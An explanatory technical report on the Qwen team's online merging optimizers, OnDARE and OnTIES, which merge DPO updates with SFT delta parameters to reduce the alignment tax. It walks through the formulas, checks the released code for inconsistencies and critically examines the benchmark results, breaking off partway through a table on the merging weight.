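# Qwen's online merging optimizers for reducing the alignment tax in RLHF

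## The alignment tax and the idea of merging models

Online merging optimizers train language models on human preferences while limiting the damage that such training can do to the models' other abilities. Keming Lu and five colleagues on the Qwen team, which builds language models at the Chinese company Alibaba, proposed them in May 2024 in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns an error signal into changes to the model's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine its output. An online merging optimizer merges each update with the parameter changes that an earlier stage, instruction training, produced. The aim is a model that people like better and that can still do arithmetic, write code and read a passage as well as before.

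### From base model to preference training

Developers usually build a chat model in stages, first training a base model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example responses so that it follows instructions. The last stage uses judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these stages at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. Paid labelers ranked the model's outputs on another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The team then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to push the SFT model towards outputs with a high predicted reward.

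This last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The Qwen team uses the term more broadly for any training on preference judgements by people or AI, as does this report. The model being trained is called the policy. The model it starts from, normally the SFT model, is kept frozen as the reference model.

A policy that chases reward alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

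maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue this objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the policy that solves the problem above has a known form:

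π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that someone prefers response y_w to response y_l depend only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses:

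L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy, relative to the reference model, raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), the algorithm the Qwen team used in most of its experiments. The loss no longer has a separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

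A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model to gain reward. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one earns a reward one point higher, the ideal policy at β = 1 makes the better response about 2.7 times as likely as the other (e to the power 1). At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 (e to the power 10). When Lu and colleagues varied β in DPO, raising it improved the average score on ability benchmarks but lowered the preference scores, while lowering it reduced the model's basic abilities.

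### What preference training can cost

The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities caused by preference training. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, which covered answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. They worried that this gives users who care about those tasks a reason to prefer the unaligned model.

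Raising the KL penalty cut the reward substantially, and scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not fully recover. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into RLHF worked better and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. The penalty may have been less effective partly because it compares the two models only on the prompts used in preference training. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the penalty does little to preserve translation ability.

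The alignment tax is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets much worse at old tasks while it learns a new one. The classic remedy is to replay some of the old training data, but Lu and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for language models because their developers seldom release the data.

Researchers define the alignment tax differently. For InstructGPT, it meant a loss relative to the base model, whereas later work mostly measures the loss relative to the SFT model, which isolates the effect of preference training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) reserves the term for the first round of alignment, such as DPO on an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. It treats further training of an already aligned model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a separate problem in which alignment goals conflict. The Qwen team made no such distinction and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct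 as one of their three reference models.

### Why two models can share one set of weights

Merging addresses the alignment tax by working on the model's parameters rather than its outputs. If θ_b is the base model's parameters and θ_r is the reference model's, the difference τ_r = θ_r − θ_b is the change made by SFT. Researchers call this difference a task vector or delta parameters. It has one entry for every weight, and adding it to θ_b restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

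These differences are small and highly redundant. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that the differences produced by SFT usually stay within 0.002, and that they could discard 90% or even 99% of them, with a suitable correction, and lose little performance. But deleting just 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves ruined the model's performance. The method also stopped working after continued pretraining, when the differences reached about 0.03. Bowen Yu and Fei Huang, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on online merging.

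Averaging the weights of two neural networks trained from separate random starting points can fail badly, because their internal units may be arranged quite differently even if they solve the same task. When networks share the early part of their training, one can often move in a straight line between their parameters without passing through a region of poor performance. This property is called linear mode connectivity, and it has been observed empirically but is not guaranteed. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the reason why models fine-tuned from one base can often be averaged directly. An SFT model and the RLHF model trained from it are good candidates for averaging, since they share all of pretraining and SFT.

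### Linear merging, TIES and DARE

The simplest method, linear merging, takes a weighted average of the two models, or equivalently of their delta parameters. Its weakness is that the models' changes can interfere with each other. If a weight increased in one model and decreased in the other, averaging leaves it near its original value and may lose what both models learned.

TIES, the method of Yadav and colleagues, deals with this in three steps. It first sets all but the largest-magnitude entries in each set of delta parameters to zero; keeping the top 20% did about as well as keeping all of them. It then adds up the remaining entries for each weight and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it discards the entries with the opposite sign, averages the rest and multiplies the result by a scaling factor. With only two models, this means keeping the larger entry wherever the signs conflict,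 and *SimMerge* (2026) states a TIES-style rule for a pair of models in this form. The Qwen team's version takes a weighted sum at the last step instead of the mean.

DARE, from Yu and colleagues, drops entries at random, regardless of their size, and multiplies each remaining entry by 1/p, where p is the share that remains. (The Qwen paper calls p the reserve rate, while the DARE paper uses p for the share dropped.) This rescaling keeps each entry's average value the same, so the expected output of each linear layer doesn't change. Without it, dropping 30% or 40% of the entries noticeably hurt performance. DARE only thins out the delta parameters, so a second rule must combine them. The Qwen team uses a weighted sum.

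A toy example with four weights shows the differences, with entries in units of 0.0001. TIES keeps the larger half of each model's entries and uses a scaling factor of 1. DARE randomly drops half of each model's entries, doubles the rest and averages the two results. In this draw, it keeps the first and third entries of model A and the second and fourth of model B.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
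|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, change from base | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B, change from base | 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Linear merge, half of each | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TIES | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DARE, one random draw | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Linear merging nearly cancels the change to the second weight, while TIES keeps only model B's change, at its full value of 5. If TIES used a weighted sum that gave half to each model, it would keep 2.5. DARE also produces 5 here, but by chance. Over many random draws, its results average out to the linear merge. A real layer adds together thousands of such entries, so the random errors can offset one another.

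None of these methods fully preserves the separate models' performance. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of the language model T5-large, each fine-tuned for a different task, plain averaging scored 59.6 and TIES scored 74.4 without tuning on validation data. The separate models averaged 88.8.

### Averaging the models before and after RLHF

The idea of using merging to reduce the alignment tax predates the Qwen paper. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared a range of remedies and found that the simplest was among the best. The final version appeared under the same title at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024 (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

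Most of their experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion parameters whose pretraining data is public. After SFT they ran a form of RLHF called rejection sampling. In each round, the model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best response to each, and the model trains on those. They measured performance on commonsense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell steadily, while commonsense scores improved at first and then dropped.

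The team then tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights (L1 and L2 penalties), training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and distillation, which penalizes departures from the SFT model's outputs. All of these reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between tax and reward than nearly every alternative. In a separate test with PPO, it also did better than stronger KL penalties. Replaying pretraining text, in amounts up to four times the RLHF data, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation.

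The effect of averaging varied by layer. The team split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and performance on the language tasks. They attribute this to early layers computing features that every task needs, such as representations of words, so that pooling two versions of these features gives every task more to draw on. The supporting theory covers a much simplified classifier, so it motivates this explanation more than it proves it.

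They built heterogeneous model averaging from this. It gives each block its own mixing ratio, fixes the mean of the ratios, and searches for the combination that makes high-reward responses from the RLHF model most likely. They recommended a mean ratio of 0.2, meaning 20% RLHF model and 80% SFT model. On Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained model built on Mistral-7B, this raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.10% to 9.32%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23, while commonsense accuracy barely changed (66.34 to 66.55). On a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. These gains are modest, and the scores have no error bars. They also omit the SFT models, so they don't show how much of the original loss the method recovered. Some of the tax remains, according to the paper.

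### From one merge to many

Lu and colleagues credit this work and also began by merging finished SFT and RLHF models. Their merges restored lost abilities but gave up much of the preference gain. They attribute this to mode connectivity itself. If performance changes smoothly along the line between two models, a merge made after training can only choose a point on that line, and few points will beat both models. Lin's results with the early layers suggest that this limit is not absolute, since using a different ratio for each block moves the merge off the line and can sometimes improve both scores. These merges are still made only after both models have finished training.

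During RLHF, by contrast, each step still updates the policy, so merging then can influence later training. The Qwen team therefore moved the merge inside the training loop and combined every update with τ_r before applying it to the policy.

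## How the online merging optimizer works

### From merging the whole policy to merging each update

Ordinary training changes the policy a little at each step t:

θ^(t+1) = θ^(t) + Δθ^(t)

Here θ^(t) is the policy's parameters and Δθ^(t) is the optimizer's update from the latest batch of preference data. Lu and colleagues treat the sum θ^(t) + Δθ^(t) as a small merge of the model with an update that represents improved human preference. If the update also represented the SFT model's abilities, training would merge the policy with the SFT model at each step.

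Their starting point was to merge the whole policy with the reference model at every step. The policy's delta parameters are τ^(t) = θ^(t) − θ_b, so the rule is:

θ^(t+1) = θ_b + F(τ^(t) + Δθ^(t)) ⊕ F(τ_r)

F makes a set of delta parameters sparse by setting some entries to zero, and ⊕ combines two sets. DARE and TIES use different versions of both.

Training with this rule was unstable and rarely converged well. It also required keeping a copy of the base model's parameters in memory. The paper doesn't explain the instability, but repeated sparsification is a likely cause. If F keeps a random half of the entries, an entry of τ^(t) has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten steps, so the policy would soon lose most of the changes made by SFT unless each merge put back a large share of τ_r. DARE would also double the surviving entries at each step, so any that survived ten steps would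 be 1,024 times too large. An offline merge avoids the problem because it applies F only once.

The team's solution was to take τ^(t) out of the merge:

θ^(t+1) = θ_b + τ^(t) + F(Δθ^(t)) ⊕ F(τ_r) = θ^(t) + F(Δθ^(t)) ⊕ F(τ_r)

Since θ_b + τ^(t) equals θ^(t), the base model disappears from the formula and only τ_r has to stay in memory. Lu and colleagues argue that little is lost, because earlier steps have already merged τ^(t) with the reference model.

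The change matters more than that argument suggests. If ⊕ is a weighted sum that gives τ_r the weight α, and F drops nothing, the original rule becomes:

θ^(t+1) = θ^(t) + (1 − α)Δθ^(t) + α(θ_r − θ^(t))

In the original rule, the last term pulls the policy back towards the SFT model, and the pull grows with the distance between them. In the relaxed rule, the last term is ατ_r, which stays the same at every step regardless of where the policy is. For example, a weight might be 0.100 in the base model, 0.102 in the SFT model and 0.103 in the policy. With no new update and an unrealistically large α of 0.1, the original rule moves the weight back to 0.1029, while the relaxed rule moves it further from the SFT model, to 0.1032. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from the two formulas.

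### OnDARE and OnTIES

Both optimizers are built on Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the size of each weight's update to the recent size of its gradients. (A gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight.) The procedure is:

1. Before training, subtract the base model from the reference model and store the result, τ_r.
2. At each step, compute the gradient g for every weight.
3. Update a running average of the gradient, m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and one of its square, v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
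4. Compute Adam's update, Δθ = −ηm/√(v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
5. Make Δθ and τ_r sparse, combine them, and add the result to the weight.

Adam's β₁ and β₂ are unrelated to the β in DPO. Because Adam divides by the square root of v, a steady gradient of any size produces an update of about η. Only the last step differs from ordinary Adam, and it doesn't depend on which loss produced the gradient, so the method can work with any preference loss.

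OnDARE uses random dropping and a weighted sum:

θ^(t) = θ^(t−1) + (1 − α)F(Δθ) + αF(τ_r)

F keeps each entry with probability p, the reserve rate, and sets it to zero otherwise. If the draws for Δθ and τ_r are independent, a reserve rate of 0.01 keeps both entries for only one weight in 10,000. About 2% of weights receive one of the two terms, and the other 98% don't change in that step. The merging therefore happens mostly across steps, as a weight receives a preference update at one step and a piece of τ_r at another.

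OnTIES gives the two terms the same weights, 1 − α and α, but its F keeps the share p of entries with the largest absolute values. It then combines the weighted entries a and b according to their signs:

- if the signs agree, a ⊕ b = a + b;
- if they differ, a ⊕ b is whichever entry has the larger absolute value.

Because τ_r never changes, this version of F selects the same entries of τ_r at every step. OnTIES therefore concentrates the SFT term on a fixed subset of the weights, while OnDARE spreads it over all of them.

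For example, a weight might have τ_r = 0.002, at the upper end of the usual range that Yu and colleagues found for SFT. If α is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and F keeps both entries, the SFT term is ατ_r = 10⁻⁸. The factor 1 − α is so close to 1 that it hardly affects Adam's update.

| Adam's update | SFT term | Change under OnDARE | Change under OnTIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 × 10⁻⁶ | +1 × 10⁻⁸ | −9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −1 × 10⁻⁶ |
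| −5 × 10⁻⁹ | +1 × 10⁻⁸ | +5 × 10⁻⁹ | +1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first update is about as large as a steady gradient would produce at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. OnDARE reduces it by 1%, and OnTIES discards the SFT term because its sign conflicts with the update's. The second update is 200 times smaller, so the SFT term outweighs it under both rules and the weight moves against the preference gradient. For this weight, OnTIES keeps the SFT term in a conflict only when Adam's update is smaller than 10⁻⁸, or 1% of the learning rate.

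### What the merges add up to

Over T steps, the OnDARE formula gives:

θ^(T) = θ_r + (1 − α) Σ F(Δθ^(t)) + α Σ F(τ_r)

On average, F keeps each entry of τ_r in a share p of the steps, so the last term has an expected value of pαTτ_r. The paper doesn't compute this sum. It holds for any dataset and any preference loss, since τ_r is fixed before training. The policy starts at θ_r = θ_b + τ_r, which means that the SFT terms alone would take it to:

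θ_b + (1 + pαT)τ_r

This point lies beyond the SFT model on the line from the base model. An offline linear merge that gives the SFT model a weight of w ends at θ_r + (1 − w)(θ_RLHF − θ_r), between the SFT and RLHF models. The online method grew out of offline merging but is a different operation. Offline merging undoes part of the preference training, while OnDARE slightly amplifies the changes made by SFT.

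The size of the exaggeration depends on the settings. The team trained in batches of 128 on UltraFeedback, whose training split has about 61,000 preference pairs, so two passes through the data take about 950 steps. If α is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and F drops nothing, the merges add about 0.5% of τ_r over those steps.

The released settings imply far less. Lu, Yu and colleagues' training script in *Online Merging Optimizers*, the paper's code repository, uses two passes, p = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁷. Over 950 steps with a batch of 128, these values add about a millionth of τ_r. But the script puts one pair on each of eight GPUs, for a batch of eight. Training then takes about 15,000 steps, which raises the total to 15 millionths.

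Rounding may remove even this. At the script's α, a τ_r entry of 0.002 contributes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers around 0.02 are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding the contribution to a weight of 0.02 leaves the weight unchanged. The contribution can change the weight only when it is added together with an Adam update, which rarely happens at p = 0.01.

In the paper, raising α from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ lowered the average benchmark score from 41.8 to 7.4. By the formula, 950 steps at the higher value add at most 9.5% of τ_r, which seems too little to cause that drop. With 15,000 steps, the total could reach 1.5 times τ_r, and the drop would be less surprising, but the paper gives the batch size as 128 for all of its experiments.

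### The missing rescaling

Lu and colleagues left DARE's rescaling by 1/p out of both online optimizers because it made training over many steps numerically unstable.

Without rescaling, random dropping leaves on average only a share p of each Adam update, so OnDARE's expected step shrinks from η to about pη. Adam can't compensate, because the dropping happens after it has normalized the update. At p = 0.01, 950 steps of OnDARE move the weights about as far, in expectation, as ten ordinary Adam steps of the same size. The paper describes training as robust down to p = 5 × 10⁻⁴, where all 950 steps together amount to less than half of one ordinary step. A higher learning rate could make up some of the difference, but the highest the team tried in these tests was 5 × 10⁻⁶. At p = 5 × 10⁻⁴, that gives an effective rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, a fortieth of the lowest learning rate in their search.

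Part of the robustness could be an artifact, because a policy that barely moves keeps the reference model's scores, so its training looks stable at any p. This wouldn't explain the gains over the reference model in the main experiments, unless those experiments used a much larger p than the script.

The repository doesn't explain how such sparse, unscaled updates could train a model well. Its optimizers have a rescaling option, but the script by Lu and colleagues turns it off, which matches the paper. Other details suggest that the published instructions differ from the code that produced the results. The sample code imports the optimizers under one pair of names and then uses another pair, so it would fail as written. The script names its output folder using a setting called SHRINK_BASE, which it never defines. It also controls merging through a variable called USE_EMA, although EMA usually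 stands for exponential moving average, a different way of smoothing training. The experiments may have scaled the updates in some way that the formula omits, or taken many more steps than the stated batch size implies.

### Random dropping without a merge

If α is zero, τ_r drops out of the formula, and OnDARE is Adam with a random part of each update discarded. Lu and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to methods such as ChildTuning, one of the baselines in their experiments.

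Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, proposed ChildTuning to reduce overfitting when fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset. The version the Qwen team used picks a random subset of weights at each step and sets the gradients of all the others to zero. Xu and colleagues argue that the resulting noise steers training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Models at such minima tend to work better on new data. Over ten runs on four language-understanding tasks, the method raised the average score of the language model BERT from 78.42 to 79.29. It made almost no difference for a similar model, RoBERTa (83.99 without it, 83.90 with it). Random dropping can therefore improve a model even without τ_r.

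ChildTuning and OnDARE at α = 0 are similar but not identical. ChildTuning drops entries from the gradient before Adam computes its running averages, and it multiplies the remaining entries by 1/p. For a steady gradient g, the average m then settles near g and √v settles near |g|/√p, so the expected update is about √p times η. OnDARE drops entries after Adam computes these averages, and its expected update is p times η. At p = 0.01 and the same learning rate, ChildTuning moves the weights about ten times as far.

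A difference in scores between the two could therefore come from the size of the updates as well as from τ_r. Running OnDARE with α = 0 would isolate the effect of τ_r. The lowest value in the paper's test of α is 10⁻⁷, which, by the arithmetic above, should behave almost exactly like zero.

### Merging every K steps

Lu and colleagues also designed a version that merges less often, to connect online merging with offline merging. It applies ordinary Adam updates for K − 1 steps and keeps a running total of them. At the Kth step, it subtracts that total from the weights, which returns the policy to its state after the previous merge. It then adds the newest update to the total, merges the sum with τ_r using the OnDARE or OnTIES rule, applies the result and starts a new total.

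With K = 1 this is the standard online optimizer. The paper describes the opposite extreme, a single merge at the end of training, as offline merging. The match is only loose. With nothing dropped, a single OnDARE merge ends at:

θ_r + (1 − α)(θ_RLHF − θ_r) + ατ_r

The first two terms are the offline linear merge of the SFT and RLHF models, with weight α on the SFT model. At α = 0.5, a typical offline weight, the extra third term would add half of τ_r to a model that already contains all of τ_r. At the tiny values of α used online, the merge would leave the RLHF model almost unchanged.

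Merging every K steps adds τ_r only T/K times, so the expected total falls to pαTτ_r/K. Between merges, the policy takes full-size Adam steps, and the gradients come from a model that has moved much further than it would under the standard version. If K doesn't divide the number of steps evenly, training ends with ordinary Adam updates that no merge follows. With K = 200 and 950 steps, these are the last 150 updates.

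### Memory, base models and software

The main drawback that Lu and colleagues acknowledge is memory use. Adam already stores two numbers for each weight, m and v, and online merging adds a third, the weight's entry in τ_r. For a model with eight billion parameters, this adds 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry or 32 at four, though a training system can divide it among its GPUs. The optimizer needs no extra passes through the model, but OnTIES has to find the largest entries of each update, which takes more computation than drawing a random mask.

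A developer also needs the base model to compute τ_r, though the sample code deletes the base model once that is done. If a chat model's base was never released, a developer can't compute τ_r for it. Where the base is available, τ_r may contain more than SFT. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it also includes Meta's earlier preference training, so the merge reinforces that too.

The method is hard to combine with LoRA because LoRA updates small added matrices, whose entries don't correspond to those of τ_r. Lu and colleagues make an exception for reference models that were also trained with LoRA. They also suggest combining online merging with GaLore, which saves memory by compressing gradients.

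The released code also doesn't support DeepSpeed, a common system for splitting large models across GPUs. Lu and colleagues instead used FSDP, another common system, which they say can also handle models of 70 billion parameters or more. FSDP must be set to preserve the original parameters, because the optimizer matches each weight to its entry in τ_r by name.

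## What the Qwen team's experiments found

Lu and colleagues ran DPO on three models with each of the two online merging optimizers and compared the results with those of ordinary training, offline merging and several older methods for reducing forgetting.

### Models, data and scores

The team trained directly on the stored responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs ranked by GPT-4. Another form of DPO takes more work because the policy writes new responses, which must then be ranked.

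Two of the reference models were versions of Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on multilingual instructions that didn't overlap with UltraFeedback. The results tables label them "Chat", but the text identifies them as SFT models. The third was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. Interconnects' *Llama 3*, a newsletter article on the release, lists rejection sampling, DPO and PPO among Meta's methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models that followed in July, describes SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. The LLaMA experiment therefore measures the alignment tax of further preference training.

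The benchmark average is the mean of seven category scores. Six categories cover the 12 public benchmarks:

- mathematics (GSM8K, Math401 and Math23K)
- coding (HumanEval, MBPP, DS1000 and CodeApex)
- instruction-following (IFEval)
- reading comprehension (CoQA and DROP)
- knowledge (MMLU)
- agent tasks, which test whether a model calls software functions correctly

The seventh category is the team's own test of code-switching, which here means slipping into the wrong language. The test has 244 queries, and most of the open-ended ones are in Chinese. The score is the share of responses that stay in the right language. Since every category counts equally, this small test has as much weight as the four coding benchmarks together.

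The preference scores come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares responses with another model's. AlpacaEval reports a percentage win rate, adjusted for response length. GPT-4 also ranked the training pairs, so these scores mainly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4's preferences and are only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

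### Baselines and tuning

The main baseline was AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The team ran it with β = 0.1, the same value they used for the online optimizers, and tried six learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Four other baselines restrained training: AdamW with the best β between 10⁻⁵ and 1, an exponential moving average (EMA), ChildTuning and LoRA. For offline merging, the team combined the reference and trained models using the linear, DARE and TIES methods, trying 15 combinations of density and weight for each.

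The team tried at least three values of each setting for the online optimizers. The paper doesn't list which values of p and α produced its main results. Each training run took about three hours on 64 GPUs. The paper's batch size of 128 would put two pairs on each GPU, which makes it more plausible for these runs than the batch size of eight in the released script.

### The main results

Each cell below gives the benchmark average, the MT-Bench score and the AlpacaEval win rate, in that order. The offline merge is the one with the highest benchmark average: DARE for the 1.8B and LLaMA models and TIES for the 7B model. (Linear merging tied with DARE on the 1.8B model but had lower preference scores.)

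| | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41.8 / 4.37 / 3.99 | 57.3 / 6.97 / 10.71 | 57.7 / 7.97 / 22.92 |
| AdamW | 41.8 / 4.59 / 4.79 | 58.4 / 7.18 / 11.66 | 58.0 / 8.04 / 24.10 |
| Best offline merge | 42.0 / 4.68 / 4.07 | 59.0 / 6.97 / 10.31 | 58.5 / 8.18 / 24.28 |
| ChildTuning | 42.1 / 4.62 / 4.75 | 58.3 / 7.07 / 11.55 | 58.2 / 8.18 / 25.05 |
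| OnTIES | 42.1 / 4.74 / 4.91 | 58.9 / 7.10 / 12.57 | 58.0 / 8.20 / disputed |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.83 / 4.84 | 59.5 / 7.30 / 11.94 | 59.3 / 8.23 / disputed |

OnDARE had the highest benchmark average and MT-Bench score on all three models, beating AdamW by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points on the benchmark average and by 0.24, 0.12 and 0.19 on MT-Bench. Some margins were small, as tuning β alone gave a benchmark average of 42.2 on the 1.8B model and 59.0 on LLaMA.

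OnDARE did less well on AlpacaEval. OnTIES beat it on the 1.8B model, and EMA had the highest score on the 7B model, at 12.92. For LLaMA, the paper's main table gives OnDARE a gain of 1.57 and OnTIES a gain of 0.84, which correspond to scores of 25.67 and 24.94, but the appendix swaps the two scores. The appendix also lists the two methods in the opposite order, so someone probably copied the column by position. Nothing in the paper shows which version is right.

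Offline merging lowered AlpacaEval scores by 0.41 to 0.96 points on the 1.8B model and by 1.35 to 1.65 on the 7B model. On LLaMA, all three merges scored slightly higher than AdamW, perhaps because the LLaMA reference model had already been trained on preference data.

Several offline merges scored outside the range of the two models that went into them, although Lu and colleagues expected the scores to fall in between. On the 7B model, TIES had a higher benchmark average than either the reference model or the AdamW model, while all three merges had lower AlpacaEval scores than both. OnDARE's higher scores are therefore stronger evidence for merging during training than Lu and colleagues' explanation of why offline merging falls short.

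### Where the benchmark gains came from

On LLaMA, OnDARE raised the code-switching score from 41.4 to 48.0. This category accounts for about 70% of the gain in the benchmark average, and a little over half on the 7B model. Excluding code-switching, OnDARE's gains over AdamW are about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 points on the three models.

The difference on LLaMA is 16 responses out of 244. On a test of that size, each score has a standard error of about three points from chance alone. The offline merges also suggest that scores on this test are erratic. The reference and AdamW models scored 41.8 and 41.4, but their linear merge scored 36.9 and their DARE merge 45.9.

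On the 1.8B model, the gain came from reading comprehension, which rose from 50.8 to 55.7 while scores for mathematics, coding and agent tasks fell. The team scored reading comprehension by the share of the correct answer's keywords that appear in the response. A longer response is more likely to include them, and the paper doesn't report response lengths, so some of this improvement could come from longer responses.

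### How reliable the differences are

Lu and colleagues estimate that unstable judging causes a standard deviation of about 0.05 in MT-Bench scores and 0.5 in AlpacaEval scores. If the errors are independent, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07 on MT-Bench and 0.7 on AlpacaEval. OnDARE's MT-Bench gains are 1.7 to 3.4 times that standard deviation. Its AlpacaEval gains on the Qwen models, 0.05 and 0.28, are well below one standard deviation and could easily be noise.

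These estimates cover only the judge. Training the same model again with a different random seed would also change its scores, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The team had enough compute for repeats, since it did 28 runs to test α alone (seven values at four learning rates each). Scores on several benchmarks are also noisier because the models answered them with random sampling. Math401 used only 101 questions, so each one is worth about a point.

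Tuning also favors methods with more combinations of settings to try. Three values each of p and α at four learning rates would give OnDARE 36 combinations, against six for AdamW. If all the combinations were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one for each method would give OnDARE an advantage of about 0.04 on MT-Bench from judge noise alone. That is too small to explain the reported gains, though training noise could enlarge it. The team doesn't report which scores it used to choose the best settings.

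OnDARE ranked first out of ten methods on two measures and three models, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. The size of its advantage is much less certain, especially on the benchmark average, for which the paper gives no error estimate.

### Whether there was a tax to reduce

At the standard β of 0.1, ordinary DPO with AdamW didn't lower the benchmark average on any of the three models, so there was no alignment tax by the paper's summary measure. The average stayed at 41.8 on the 1.8B model and rose on the other two, from 57.3 to 58.4 and from 57.7 to 58.0.

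AdamW did lower six of the 21 category scores:

| Model | Category | Reference | AdamW | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Reading comprehension | 52.2 | 50.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Agent tasks | 70.8 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Coding | 23.0 | 22.1 | 22.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Code-switching | 75.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Coding | 39.5 | 39.3 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Code-switching | 41.8 | 41.4 | 48.0 |

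OnDARE recovered all or most of the loss in four cases and made it worse in the other two. The clearest loss in LLaMA's coding was on DS1000, a test of data-science programming, where the score fell from 29.9 to 26.5 with AdamW and to 25.1 with OnDARE.

So the main experiments mostly show that the method raised scores further when there was little average loss to prevent. This is useful, but it is different from solving the problem Ouyang and colleagues found with InstructGPT.

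The team got a better test of the tax by weakening the KL constraint, lowering β on the 7B model from 0.1 to as little as 0.001. AdamW and OnTIES performed about equally at 0.1, but OnTIES had a clearly higher benchmark average at lower values. At 0.001, AdamW's MT-Bench score fell to 6.25, below the reference model's 6.97, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9.

This is the paper's strongest evidence that an online merging optimizer protects a model. But at β = 0.001 OnTIES only roughly kept the reference model's preference score, so the training did little harm but also brought little improvement. The protection may also come from OnTIES dropping part of each update rather than from τ_r, since a policy that takes smaller steps has less opportunity to go wrong. The team's search over AdamW's learning rates makes this explanation less likely, but with a low p OnTIES can take much smaller steps than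 any in that search. The comparison didn't include ChildTuning, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### Varying the merging weight

The team varied α on the 1.8B model using OnDARE:

| α | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.2 | 3.13 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 40.1 | 4.37 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.8 | 4.66 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 41.6 | 4.76 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.1 | 4.79 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 39.2 | 4.85 |

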